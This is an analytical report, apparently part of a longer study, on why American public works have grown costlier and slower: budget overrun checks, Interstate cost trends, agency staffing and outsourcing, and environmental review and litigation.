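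### Whether outside checks work

The British government made reference class forecasting mandatory for major projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park 2021) compares 39 large transport projects approved after that date with 50 large public projects from an earlier Treasury review. The average overrun was 38% in the earlier group and 5% in the later one. The later British projects also did better than 68 American projects planned without the method. In Britain, 62% of projects finished within budgets intended to be sufficient 50% of the time, while in the United States, 53% finished within budgets intended to be sufficient 70% of the time.

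Part of the British improvement is automatic because Park counts contingency as part of the budget. A larger allowance therefore reduces the overrun even if the project costs just as much. The two British groups also contain different kinds of project, and the study leaves out cancelled and unfinished projects as well as cost increases during planning. The Institute for Government's *HS2*, a review of lessons from Britain's unfinished high-speed railway, calls optimism bias "a perennial problem" despite the official guidance.

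Since 2000, Norway has required consultants chosen by the finance ministry to check the estimates for large public projects before parliament approves them. Firms that have already worked on a project cannot review it. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 18 large road projects from before the reform with 22 from after it. On average, the earlier projects ran 13% over budget and the later ones came in 10.8% under. The share of projects over budget fell from 72% to 27%. Small road projects, which had no outside checks, showed no such improvement, which makes it more likely that the checks were responsible.

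However, the estimates went from too low to too high by nearly as much, so they did not become more accurate. This is partly by design, since parliament normally budgets only slightly less than the amount planners think has an 85% chance of being enough. To discourage agencies from spending the reserve, Norway gives them a lower target, roughly the amount with a 50% chance of being enough, and they need a ministry's consent to exceed it. According to NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme*, outside checks are now compulsory for projects above NOK 1 billion, or NOK 300 million for digital projects.

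Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether reference class forecasting can counter deliberate deception. According to Park, Kahneman thought it could if an independent body did the checking, because the forecast bypasses the promoter's figures. Flyvbjerg saw less potential for it where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Promoters might also respond to a known uplift by lowering their initial estimates further.

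Eliasson's more basic objection is that uplifts correct the budget but not the choice of project. In the example of ten projects, adding 45% to every estimate would raise the lowest from 69 to about 100, so the government would budget the right amount. But the ranking would stay the same, so if true costs differed, the government could still pass over a cheaper project whose estimate happened to be too high. Uplifts can improve the choice when the options belong to different classes, such as building a data centre for public compute or renting time from a cloud company.

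Eliasson proposes investigating more projects than the government can afford to build and cancelling the weaker ones once their costs are clearer. He acknowledges that this is expensive and slow. A government that needs a monitoring system within two or three years may have time to compare a few designs, but probably not to develop each one until its cost is well known.

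## Whether public building has become dearer and slower

Overruns have stayed flat over 70 years, but this doesn't show whether the things governments build have become more expensive. Evidence of declining capacity would be that the same thing now costs more, after inflation, or takes longer to build than it once did. Even then, the cause might be harder ground, higher wages or a better road rather than a weaker government.

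### The cost of an Interstate mile

The best evidence comes from the Interstate Highway System, the US motorway network that Congress began funding on a large scale in 1956. Planners had settled most of the routes by then, and federal standards for lanes, speeds and access changed little afterwards, so a mile built in 1985 is fairly comparable to one built in 1960. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that real spending per new mile more than tripled from the 1960s to the 1980s. Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reproduced their results using the original code and restricted data, and the results held up under several further checks.

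Brooks and Liscow digitised yearly federal records of each state's spending on new Interstate construction and matched them to the opening dates of one-mile segments. Because states spend money before a road opens, Brooks and Liscow assigned to each year's new miles 45% of that year's spending, 38% of the previous year's and 17% of the year before that. They grouped the years from 1958 to 1993 into six equal periods. In their 2021 draft, a mile cost $8.5 million on average in 1958–63 and about $16 million more than that by the mid-1980s, in 2016 dollars.

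States might have built the easy miles first. To check, Brooks and Liscow estimated

spending per mile = constant + period effect + β × geography + state effect + error

where geography covers the slope of the land, the presence of rivers and wetlands, and the population density along the miles that each state opened in each period. The state effect absorbs anything about a state that stays constant. If later miles had cost more because they crossed hills and cities, the period effects would have shrunk once geography entered the equation, but they hardly moved. Historians' accounts also suggest that states did not save the hard miles for last. Officials in the 1950s expected to finish in about 13 years and rushed into construction whatever was ready.

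Official price indices show much less than a tripling. SSRC's *Steps Toward an Improved Measure of Prices for Transportation* compares two of them with the Brooks and Liscow series, which rises much faster. The indices track the prices of a fixed list of items, such as a ton of concrete. If engineers start using twice as much concrete per mile, the index stays flat even though each mile costs more.

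### What rose along with the cost

To look for causes, Brooks and Liscow compared average spending per mile before 1970 with the average from 1970 onwards. After allowing for geography, the difference was $5.9 million. For each possible cause they calculated

explained rise = β(before) × (average after 1970 − average before 1970)

where β(before) is how strongly the factor went together with spending per mile before 1970. Suppose that states whose families earned $1,000 more spent $0.2 million more per mile, and that incomes then rose by $10,000. Income would "explain" $2 million of the rise, whether or not it caused any of it.

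| Factor | Share of the rise it explains |
|---|---|
| Construction wages and payroll | 6% (not statistically significant) |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
| Court cases about land use | 38% |
| Income, home values and court cases together | 65% |

Materials prices rose little in real terms. Land and early engineering work together made up less than 18% of spending in most years, and that share fell. Wages, materials prices and land costs did not rise enough to explain the increase, so builders must mainly have been using more labour and materials per mile.

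The finding that income and home values explain about half of the rise is less certain than the tripling itself. The calculation relies on the link between income and spending before 1970, yet in a separate regression Brooks and Liscow found no statistically significant link in those years. They acknowledge that the two methods give different results. The estimate has also fallen since the 2019 draft, which attributed almost all of the increase to income and home values.

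Brooks and Liscow suggest that costs also rose because of "citizen voice", their term for the laws, court rulings and social movements of the late 1960s and early 1970s that gave citizens more power to challenge government projects. One of these laws introduced federal environmental review. Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit is an example of citizen voice raising costs. The state built one leg in the 1960s with little resistance. The next leg, in the 1980s, would have split a largely Jewish community, whose activists opposed it for decades and sued. The state hired a rabbi as a consultant, sank the whole leg below ground level, and added noise walls, footpaths and three 700-foot plazas over the road. That leg cost three times as much as the first.

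The national data fit this account. From 1970, spending rose with income, and by the late 1970s an extra $9,000 of family income was associated with $7.3 million more in spending per mile. Builders put up almost no noise walls before the early 1970s and steadily more after 1974. The share of Interstate miles with elevated road rose by 28%, and routes became less direct. But court cases add only 12 percentage points to what income and home values explain, and richer residents might have obtained better roads without new legal rights.

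The measurement of the tripling is reliable, but the explanations for it are correlations. Citizens gained their new powers across the whole country within a few years, which left no unaffected states to serve as a comparison, and incomes and house prices were rising at the same time. Brooks and Liscow call their discussion of citizen voice speculative.

Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe estimate in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* (2024) that the price of building one mile of a single highway lane at least doubled between 1984 and 2008. They found no support for three common explanations: a shift towards urban construction, union labour, and building in environmentally sensitive areas. They suspect that projects came to include more unnecessary or ancillary work, but they could not observe this directly.

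### Private building

Government is not the obvious cause of the rising cost of public works, because private builders did not keep improving over the same period. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per construction worker, across public and private work together, was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Lack of investment doesn't explain the fall, since capital per worker grew slightly faster than in the rest of the economy.

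The measured decline in construction productivity depends heavily on how statisticians adjust for inflation. They calculate real output by dividing the money value of construction by an index of construction prices. Until 1969 that index rose at almost the same rate as prices in general, but from 1970 it rose by 5.5% a year, compared with 3.4% for the whole economy. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, construction productivity grew nearly as fast as productivity elsewhere. If the construction index counts improvements in quality as price increases, it overstates the decline.

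Counting completed homes gives a measure of productivity that doesn't depend on price indices. Builders of single-family houses completed 2.63 houses per worker per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But new houses became larger, and the floor area completed per worker grew by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Stagnation therefore describes the record for houses better than collapse, although floor area does not capture improvements such as better insulation.

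*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extends the count of homes per construction worker back to 1900. Homes per worker stayed flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply. The long rise shows that construction productivity can improve. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues blame local land-use rules for the decline. In their model, large projects are less likely to win approval than small ones, so developers propose smaller projects. Small projects keep firms small, because many sites are harder to manage than a few, and small firms have less reason to invest in new methods.

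Several of the model's predictions hold. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. Construction firms earn over 5% less revenue per employee where land-use rules are stricter by roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. This estimate assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal, but nobody has established that share. Productive firms also tend to grow, which would create the same pattern even without regulation.

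Private building costs seem to have risen much less than highway costs. According to D'Amico and colleagues, the real cost of building a basic 1,800-square-foot house, excluding land, rose by 18% between 1985 and 2021. But the house's design is nearly fixed, while highway planners were free to add bridges and noise walls, so we can't infer from the gap whether public builders became less efficient or simply built more elaborate roads. The large cost overruns of nuclear plants don't settle whether public building has become more expensive either, because they don't show whether newer plants cost more than older ones.

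### Whether the money bought better roads

Richer people usually want quieter streets and cleaner air, and they can afford them. A highway that cuts a neighbourhood in two looks cheap in the government's accounts because they leave out the harm to residents. If the state sinks the road below ground level, spending rises but society may be better off overall. Safety may have improved too. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, found that states that spent more per mile went on to have fewer deaths on their Interstates, though this is also a correlation.

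Quality probably accounts for part of the increase. A noise wall, for example, costs roughly $2 million per mile, an eighth of the $16 million increase. But taxpayers may not have gotten full value, because the federal government paid 90% of the bill and states had little reason to refuse expensive additions. A state that added a $10 million overpass paid only $1 million, so the overpass could benefit the state even if residents valued it at $2 million. Spending also varied widely among states, with Delaware spending just over $50 million per mile and North Dakota about $3 million. Differences in terrain and population density account for only part of such gaps, especially after 1970. Brooks and Liscow estimate that the network would have cost 40% less if no state had spent more per mile than the median state.

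Foreign costs are harder to reconcile with the idea that wealth makes roads expensive. City Journal's *Red State Building Blues* describes a four-lane Spanish motorway, mostly complete in 2021, that cost an estimated $9.3 million per mile, close to what an American mile cost around 1960. The article reports similar prices in Scandinavia, where incomes are high. The comparison favors Spain, since it sets one rural road against an American average that includes cities. But Brooks and Liscow found no foreign project, in any period, that cost as much per mile as the American average in the mid-1980s. Most of their foreign data come from developing countries, so the Spanish and Scandinavian examples are more relevant to the argument about wealth.

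Construction may also be cheaper abroad because residents have weaker rights to object. The Urban Institute, an American think tank, has praised Italy and Turkey for consulting residents on transit projects earlier and more effectively. Pedestrian Observations' *How Much Community Outreach Does the Urban Institute Think Italy and Turkey* (2026) counters that decisions there are rather top-down and citizens have little say. If so, an American government could match those countries' costs only by giving residents less influence, which some voters would not consider an improvement in capacity.

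### Evidence against decline

Mehrotra and colleagues argue that the price of a new lane-mile is the wrong measure for a network that lasts for decades. They estimate the cost of providing each mile that a vehicle travels:

user cost = (r × value of the network + cost of wear) ÷ vehicle miles travelled

Here *r* is the real interest rate, so the first term is what the government could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If the value of the network doubles while the interest rate halves, that term stays the same, so extra traffic lowers the cost per vehicle mile. Something like this happened between 1994 and 2008, when user cost fell by nearly half. The Interstates also became smoother. A typical vehicle's suspension moved about 110 inches per mile in 1992 and about 85 in 2008.

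Drivers and taxpayers benefited from this, but most of the fall in user cost came from lower interest rates, which highway departments don't control. Mehrotra and colleagues say that user cost would have risen dramatically if rates had not fallen. The smoother roads are better evidence of state capacity, because highway departments had to keep up with resurfacing while traffic grew substantially.

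### Build times

There is much less evidence that building has become slower. The Interstate programme took over 40 years instead of the expected 13, but that is a delay relative to a forecast, and most of the miles opened in the first two decades. Higher costs did slow the later stages, because federal funds were limited each year. A state that received $100 million could build almost 12 miles at the early price but only four at the mid-1980s price.

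Individual segments usually took little time to build. In the 2019 draft, 72% of the segments with known dates opened within three years of the start of work. But Brooks and Liscow had start dates for only 3% of segments finished before 1966, compared with 80% of later ones, so these records can't show whether construction slowed. They also leave out the years before work began, when opponents of Interstate 696 caused most of its delay.

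### How far the decline extends

Construction productivity has also been weak outside the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson found that output per construction worker fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies. The steep rise in highway costs may be limited to the United States, since the foreign projects that Brooks and Liscow collected show no upward trend. However, only two of those projects date from before 1990.

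These studies measure physical construction, not whether governments have become worse at collecting taxes, inspecting companies or recruiting specialists. A general decline in state capacity is therefore unproven, even for the United States, and British transport projects came much closer to their budgets after 2003 than earlier public projects had. For public compute, the construction record applies to the data centre building and its power lines. The chips and servers come from factories, and American manufacturing workers produced more than nine times as much per head in 2020 as in 1950.

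## Staff, pay and dependence on contractors

American highway costs tripled even though wages and the prices of land and materials did not rise enough to explain it. One possible reason is that public agencies have become worse at buying roads. American governments rarely build infrastructure themselves. Their staff plan a project, approve the design, invite bids, choose a firm and check its work, so losing skilled staff can raise the price at any of these stages.

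The argument is that private pay rises faster than public pay, so experienced engineers leave and the agency hires consultants to do their work. With few engineers of its own, the agency struggles to notice when a design is too elaborate or a plan is incomplete. Construction firms bid higher on vague plans to cover the risk, and some don't bid at all, which means the remaining firms can charge more. After work starts, gaps in the plans lead to change orders (alterations to a signed contract), which the agency has to negotiate with a firm it can no longer easily replace.

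### Public pay and headcount

Liscow collected official comparisons of federal and private pay for similar work. The gap grew from almost nothing in the early 1960s to as much as 35% in the mid-2010s, and it was 24% in 2022. These figures leave out pensions and other benefits. The method also changed over the years, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Staffing at public agencies did not keep up with the workload. State highway departments lost about 40,000 employees between 1997 and 2020, a fifth of their workforce, although total state employment rose. The number of civil engineers in government barely changed between 1997 and 2022, while real public spending on infrastructure rose from $597 billion to $857 billion a year. The number of civil engineers in the private sector more than doubled over the same period. Liscow infers that governments outsourced more of their engineering,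 though some of the new private engineers may have worked for private clients. Slow hiring makes vacancies harder to fill. Cleveland's transit authority lost applicants during a hiring process that had 86 steps and took five months on average.

### Staffing, bidders and costs in 50 states

In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) tested whether staffing and competition are related to what states pay. In 2022 they surveyed state officials and road-building firms about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of two-lane road. Resurfacing rarely provokes organised opposition, so lawsuits and "citizen voice" are unlikely to explain differences in its cost. They received answers from 123 officials (about 13.5% of those contacted) and 211 contractors (about 3%). Their cost data came from 250 resurfacing projects, five picked at random from each state.

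In this survey, 88% of officials and 59% of contractors said that highway departments were understaffed. But SSTI's *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs* (2023) points out that few of them chose agency capacity when asked what causes cost overruns. Contractors were much more likely to blame the agency's planning, which may suffer when staff are short of time.

The estimate for staffing comes from a regression:

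log(cost per mile) = constant − 0.263 × staff − 0.011 × bidders + controls + error

Here "staff" is the number of state highway employees per 1,000 residents, and the controls include local wages, population density and weather. One more employee per 1,000 residents is associated with costs about 23% lower. (Liscow gives 26%, which is the coefficient before conversion from logarithms.) An increase that large would more than double staff in the average state, which has 0.92 employees per 1,000 residents. A 10% increase in staff there is associated with costs about 2.4% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the one-employee estimate runs from costs about 44% lower to 6% higher, so staffing may have no effect.

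The best-known result on competition is that each additional bidder is associated with about 8% lower costs. The regression above shows almost no such link. The 8% figure appears only in a smaller sample of 94 projects in 19 states, after adjusting for the department's own estimate of each project's cost. The adjustment makes sense because the features that make a job expensive can also affect how many firms bid, but the smaller sample makes the result less certain. Competition is clearly thin, however. Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, reports an average of 3.3 bidders per project, with two or fewer on a third of projects.

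Liscow and colleagues also compared 79 survey measures with costs. Most, including those about corruption, showed no relationship. Of the links that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, the largest was with the belief that consultants raise costs. States one standard deviation higher on that belief paid 19% more per lane-mile. Consultants' fees can't be the direct reason, because the cost figures include only payments to the construction firm. The question also measured opinions about consultants rather than how much work they did, and people in states with high costs may be more likely to blame them.

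### Experienced engineers in California

*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) offers better evidence of cause and effect. It links California highway projects to the engineers who ran them and follows the state's 12 highway districts over time. When an additional 1% of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects awarded that year rose by 4.3%. Projects also took about 12 days longer, compared with an average of 366 days. The extra cost was about six times what the state saved in pay.

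Many of the engineers retired soon after qualifying for a pension at 50, so their ages partly determined when they left. This makes it less likely that troubled projects caused the retirements, though a heavy workload could still have led some engineers to retire. The median project's cost rose by only 2.3%, which was not statistically significant, so a few expensive projects probably account for much of the effect.

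The researchers also compared engineers who lead projects from planning to completion. They measured an engineer's quality by how much more he or she earned than others with the same job title in the same year. Costs were 14% lower under an engineer at the 75th percentile of quality than under one at the 25th. The comparison is among state engineers, although The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) presents the 14% as the saving from using state engineers instead of consultants.

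A project leader one standard deviation better saves an estimated $1.44 million per project, and the median leader handles 0.52 projects a year:

$1.44 million × 0.52 ≈ $749,000 a year

The average project leader costs the state $154,000 in salary and benefits, while senior engineers in private firms earn between $210,000 and $380,000. A few very large projects raise the estimated saving. On the median project, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile saves $384,000, or about $200,000 a year at the same pace, which is still more than the average leader costs.

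These results support paying more to keep experienced engineers. They provide less evidence on whether to expand the workforce, because a new graduate doesn't replace someone who has managed contracts for 25 years.

### New York and cheaper cities

The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, studied why the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line would in cheaper places. The group compared the subway mainly with projects in Italy, Istanbul and Sweden, and divided the excess cost into five factors that multiply together.

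| Source of extra cost | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized stations and costly digging methods | 2.06 | 2.1 |
| Custom-made systems and station finishes | 1.35 | 2.8 |
| Labour | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Procurement | 1.85 | 7.7 |
| Design, planning and project management | 1.2 | 9.3 |

The labour multiplier comes from labour's share of construction costs, which is about 25% in the cheaper places and about half in New York. For a project that costs $100 in a cheaper place, $75 goes on everything other than labour. If those other costs are the same in New York, labour there must also cost $75, which brings the total to $150, or 1.5 times as much.

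Weak staffing affects the last two rows most directly. The researchers attribute the procurement multiplier to too few staff to manage contractors, too little competition, hostile relations with contractors and contracts that shift risk to private firms. Design and management contracts came to 21% of construction costs in New York, compared with 5–10% in France. But if New York had matched the cheaper places in both rows and changed nothing else, the line would still have cost about four times as much as in those places.

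Staffing could explain more of the excess if it also led to the oversized stations. The Transit Costs Project thinks it did, because consultants need a client with enough technical knowledge to reject elaborate designs. The MTA, the city's transit agency, instead points to high wages, the city's density and its large ridership. It says that it carries 40% of American public transport riders, who need bigger stations and longer trains. Longer trains justify longer platforms, but they don't explain why the excavation at 96th Street was 2.6 times as long as its platform, when excavations in the cheaper places were only 3–20% longer than theirs.

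The multipliers are rough estimates. The researchers worked backwards from contracts and interviews and put the labour factor between 1.3 and 1.7. Because they compared only a handful of cities, many differences between the expensive and cheap ones could be mistaken for causes of high costs.

Boston's transit agency at first had four to six full-time employees managing the Green Line Extension, the largest capital project in its history. Consultants spent time on obviously unviable options, such as a tunnel under an existing rail corridor, and nobody at the agency stopped them. After that version of the project failed because of growing costs, the agency hired a programme manager, who assembled an internal team. Milan has kept such a team for decades in a city-owned engineering firm, which plans and designs the metro and now advises other cities. American agencies once worked in a similar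 way. According to IFP's *Put transit staff in charge of their own projects*, agencies with hundreds of their own engineers and managers oversaw much of the rail construction in Washington, Atlanta and San Francisco between the 1970s and the 1990s.

### Why agencies outsource

Rules and staff limits sometimes push agencies to use consultants. NOTUS, a news outlet, reports that many federal transport grants make it fairly easy to pay consultants but harder to pay in-house staff. A review by Caltrans, California's transport department, describes a Texas law that required 35% of the state's annual engineering services to go to consultants. In Washington State, pressure to shrink the transport department led it to use more consultants. Outsourcing may weaken such agencies further, but a bigger salary budget alone would not reverse it, because the rules and staff limits would remain.

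Contractors often make sense for skills that an agency needs only briefly. A city that builds one tunnel in a generation has little reason to keep tunnel designers on its payroll, while a consulting firm can move them to the next city. Smaller places can also share expertise, as Italian cities do when they hire Milan's firm. But a Los Angeles engineer told the Transit Costs Project that outsourced planning with little public oversight worked well for car parks and not for urban rail, which has many more parts to coordinate.

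A stalled motorway project in Boston suggests that progress can depend more on the client than on the consultant. In *Outsourcing the Drawing Board*, Miller describes the state's plan to replace an elevated section of Interstate 90. Thirteen years after planning began, officials had still not settled major parts of the design, and the state had lost $327 million in federal money by not spending it in time. Miller, who is running for office on a promise to hire more in-house staff, blames the state's reliance on the engineering firm VHB. But VHB also worked on nine of Boston's ten largest active developments in 2024, and most of those are moving ahead. Miller attributes the difference partly to private developers' ability to direct the firm. Private developments probably also involve fewer parties with a say over the design.

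### The federal staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025 and 2026, partly by encouraging early retirement. Such departures proved expensive in California. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as the size of its workforce.

Auditors have begun to find effects of federal staff losses. The GAO found that these losses had reduced oversight of the security of nuclear material, and that the responsible agency had lost more people than it gained in its recent hiring (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). An inspector general concluded that layoffs at the Education Department had hindered work that Congress requires (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally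 mandated activities, inspector general reports*). The GAO also found that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had cut staff without considering the effects on its response to future disasters (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*).

Public satisfaction with federal services also fell in 2026, the first overall decline in five years on an annual scorecard. Heckman (2026), in *Federal workforce cuts linked to lower satisfaction scores across government services*, connects the fall to the cuts, though other policy changes could have contributed. These findings on oversight and services don't show whether federal projects now cost more or take longer. Such effects would take time to appear in projects that last many years.

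### Judging what the government buys

The same problem arises when governments buy software. Before the failed 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, the agency in charge had three contractors for every employee. The GAO found that the agency had directed contractors while key technical requirements were still unknown.

Checking technology that other people have built also takes expertise. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), an article for the news organisation ProPublica, describes a tiny federal office meant to ensure the security of the cloud services that agencies use. DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, targeted the office early on. The government also relies on outside assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims, but the companies pay these assessors. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be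 lenient, and a small office has few people to recheck the assessor's work.

An agency can hire outsiders to do a job, but it generally needs enough expertise of its own to specify the work and recognise a bad result. An AI safety institute could pay a private laboratory to test a model, for instance, but its staff would have to know whether the tests were hard enough. Such expertise can cost little compared with the project it protects. Planning, research and administration made up less than 3% of the cost of the Interstates in 1975, when most of the network was already open.

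## Permits, lawsuits and public consultation

Even an agency with enough skilled staff has to follow procedures before it can build, and opponents can sue to enforce them. Political scientists use the term veto point for a stage at which an agency, court or group can stop or delay a project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, added several veto points to American projects. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project, it must study the environmental effects. The agency may still choose a harmful option, as long as the study covers the harm. Opponents therefore usually sue over gaps in the study.

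### One railway's path through review

A coalition of Utah counties wants to build the Uinta Basin Railway, an 88-mile line that would carry crude oil to the national rail network. The project needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator. In June 2019 the Board announced that it would prepare an environmental impact statement, the most detailed kind of review.

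The Board began with scoping, in which it asked the public which effects and alternatives to study. It chose three possible routes, plus the option of building nothing. It published a draft statement in October 2020 and took comments until February 2021, well beyond the 45-day minimum given in a memo by the House Natural Resources Committee (2024). It published the final statement, which responded to the comments, in August 2021. With appendices, the final statement was more than 3,600 pages long. Agencies must then wait at least 30 days before deciding, and the Board approved the railway that December.

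Eagle County in Colorado, which expected more oil trains, sued, as did several environmental groups. In August 2023 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval, largely because the Board had not properly studied the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025. The Board took 30 months from its first notice to approve the line, and the Supreme Court ruled 41 months after that.

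### How long reviews take

The railway's statement took about 26 months from notice to final version, which was also the median for statements finished in 2024. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, reports that median in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 final statements. The median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

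Environmental impact statements have also become much longer since the 1970s. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that state highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages. The median length peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, according to the think tank R Street (2021). A 2023 law limits most statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation, but appendices don't count towards the page limit.

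About 99% of federal decisions require only an environmental assessment, which is shorter than an environmental impact statement, or a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that an agency has already judged harmless. Of the 275,636 reviews for the 2009 economic stimulus, only 841 were completed impact statements. But these counts treat resurfacing a road the same as building a power line across three states, so the 99% figure is of little use for judging the projects that matter most here.

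NEPA does not account for all the time a review takes, either. The Council on Environmental Quality notes that work on a statement may pause because the applicant changes its plans, money runs out or another agency is slow. After the final statement, agencies took a median of 2.8 months to issue a decision, though the rules required them to wait only 30 days. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Bennon and Wilson also cite research attributing slow reviews to staff turnover and small budgets. Where these are the cause, hiring more reviewers could save time without weakening the law.

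### How often opponents sue

Bennon and Wilson followed 355 transport and energy projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of the projects before construction, including nearly two-thirds of the solar farms, 50% of the pipelines, 38% of the wind farms and 31% of the transmission lines. Of all these suits, 89% included a claim under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The figures for each project type are less certain because the sample contained only 171 energy projects. The sample also left out projects whose sponsors gave up before the review ended.

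Ruple and Race (2020), however, reviewed 1,499 federal court cases and concluded that people may overstate the burden of NEPA litigation. Federal agencies make tens of thousands of decisions a year, but reported an average of only 115 NEPA lawsuits a year between 2001 and 2013. This is compatible with the 28% figure because opponents sue over large decisions far more often than small ones. The 28% is more relevant to a government planning a big data centre or a new power line.

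The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in which opponents challenged a permit or review. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the disputed permit or review. An opponent with a weak case can therefore still delay a project for years, particularly if lenders won't release money until the case is over.

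Lawsuits don't seem to be the most common reason projects go unfinished. Bennon and Wilson found that the energy sectors, which rely more on private money than transport does, had quicker reviews and more lawsuits. More energy projects were cancelled, but a larger share were also completed. Funding could explain the difference in completion rates better than litigation does.

### The cost of avoiding lawsuits

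An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to study every effect a judge might ask about, even a trivial one. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials said that when they decided whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement, they often gave more weight to the likelihood of litigation, public controversy and political attention than to the project's likely environmental effects.

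Spending longer on reviews may protect agencies against legal challenges. R Street found that agencies that take longer tend to win more often in court, while the Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. But the Forest Service also approves logging, which attracts lawsuits however carefully officials write their reviews, so the comparison can't show how much the extra time helps.

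The delay from defensive work could exceed the delay from the lawsuits themselves. Suppose that 100 large projects go through review, that opponents sue over 28, and that each lawsuit stops work for 534 days, the median length of Forest Service cases in a 2018 study. The total delay is

28 × 534 days ≈ 41 years

If the agency also spends six extra months on every review to protect itself, that adds

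100 × 6 months = 50 years

The six months is an invented figure. The real one is unknown because nobody can observe the statement an agency would have written without the threat of a lawsuit. The first total would be smaller if it accounted for the many lawsuits that don't stop work. If defensive writing does deter opponents, court records will make the problem look smaller as agencies become more cautious.

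Agencies and developers can also offer objectors concessions to end their opposition. The Forest Service came to settle almost a third of its cases, and settlements often give challengers part of what they want. Similar concessions to "citizen voice" may have raised the cost of American highways. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the economist Jacob Hochard expects data-centre developers to offer more local benefits, such as paved roads or a new school. Some of these concessions compensate people for real harm, so they aren't all waste. Direct paperwork costs are small by comparison. The Department of Energy paid an average of $5.8 million per impact statement between 2003 and 2012, about 0.6% of the budget of a billion-dollar project.

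### Whether procedure has displaced results

The law professor Nicholas Bagley makes the broadest case against these procedures in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He doubts lawyers' two usual defences of procedure, that it makes agencies legitimate and that it protects them from capture by special interests. He thinks people judge a government largely by whether it solves their problems, so an agency that follows every rule and achieves nothing loses their trust. Procedure can also help special interests, because a large company can afford to file long comments and lawsuits while most citizens can't. And it favours the status quo, since an agency usually needs far more paperwork to act than to do nothing.

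Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, makes a similar argument about software in *Recoding America* (2023). In one of her examples, contractors building the ground system for GPS satellites had to include a component that slowed the system down. Federal guidance had only recommended the component, but the recommendation became a requirement as it passed through layers of officials. Pahlka blames a culture in which following the process protects an official's career better than delivering a working system.

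In *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson (2025) focus on Democrats, who they say attach too many goals to each project. For instance, companies that wanted more than $150 million in federal subsidies for chip factories had to submit a plan for their workers' child care. Liscow says both parties contributed to the wider problem, because the right wanted to shrink government and the left wanted citizens to be able to challenge it in court.

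These arguments rest mostly on cases in which procedure did damage. Books rarely cover a bad project that an agency dropped after the first public comments, so we can't judge from these cases whether procedure does more harm than good overall. Bennon and Wilson think NEPA has helped the environment on net, because an agency that has to study harm will sometimes avoid it, though they can't measure how much. Competitive bidding makes it harder for an official to give a contract to a friend. Procedure can also restrain a government that acts in bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official reason for it was contrived.

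These objections weaken Bagley's point about legitimacy more than his point about the status quo. Reviews take time whether or not they improve decisions, and a government that must act within two years may not have that time. But this is at least as strong an argument for shorter procedures with firm deadlines as it is for abolishing the procedures.

### Permitting reform since 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations and left each agency to write its own procedures. That May, the Supreme Court ruled on the Utah railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and depth of a review, and that the Board did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, that the railway might encourage.

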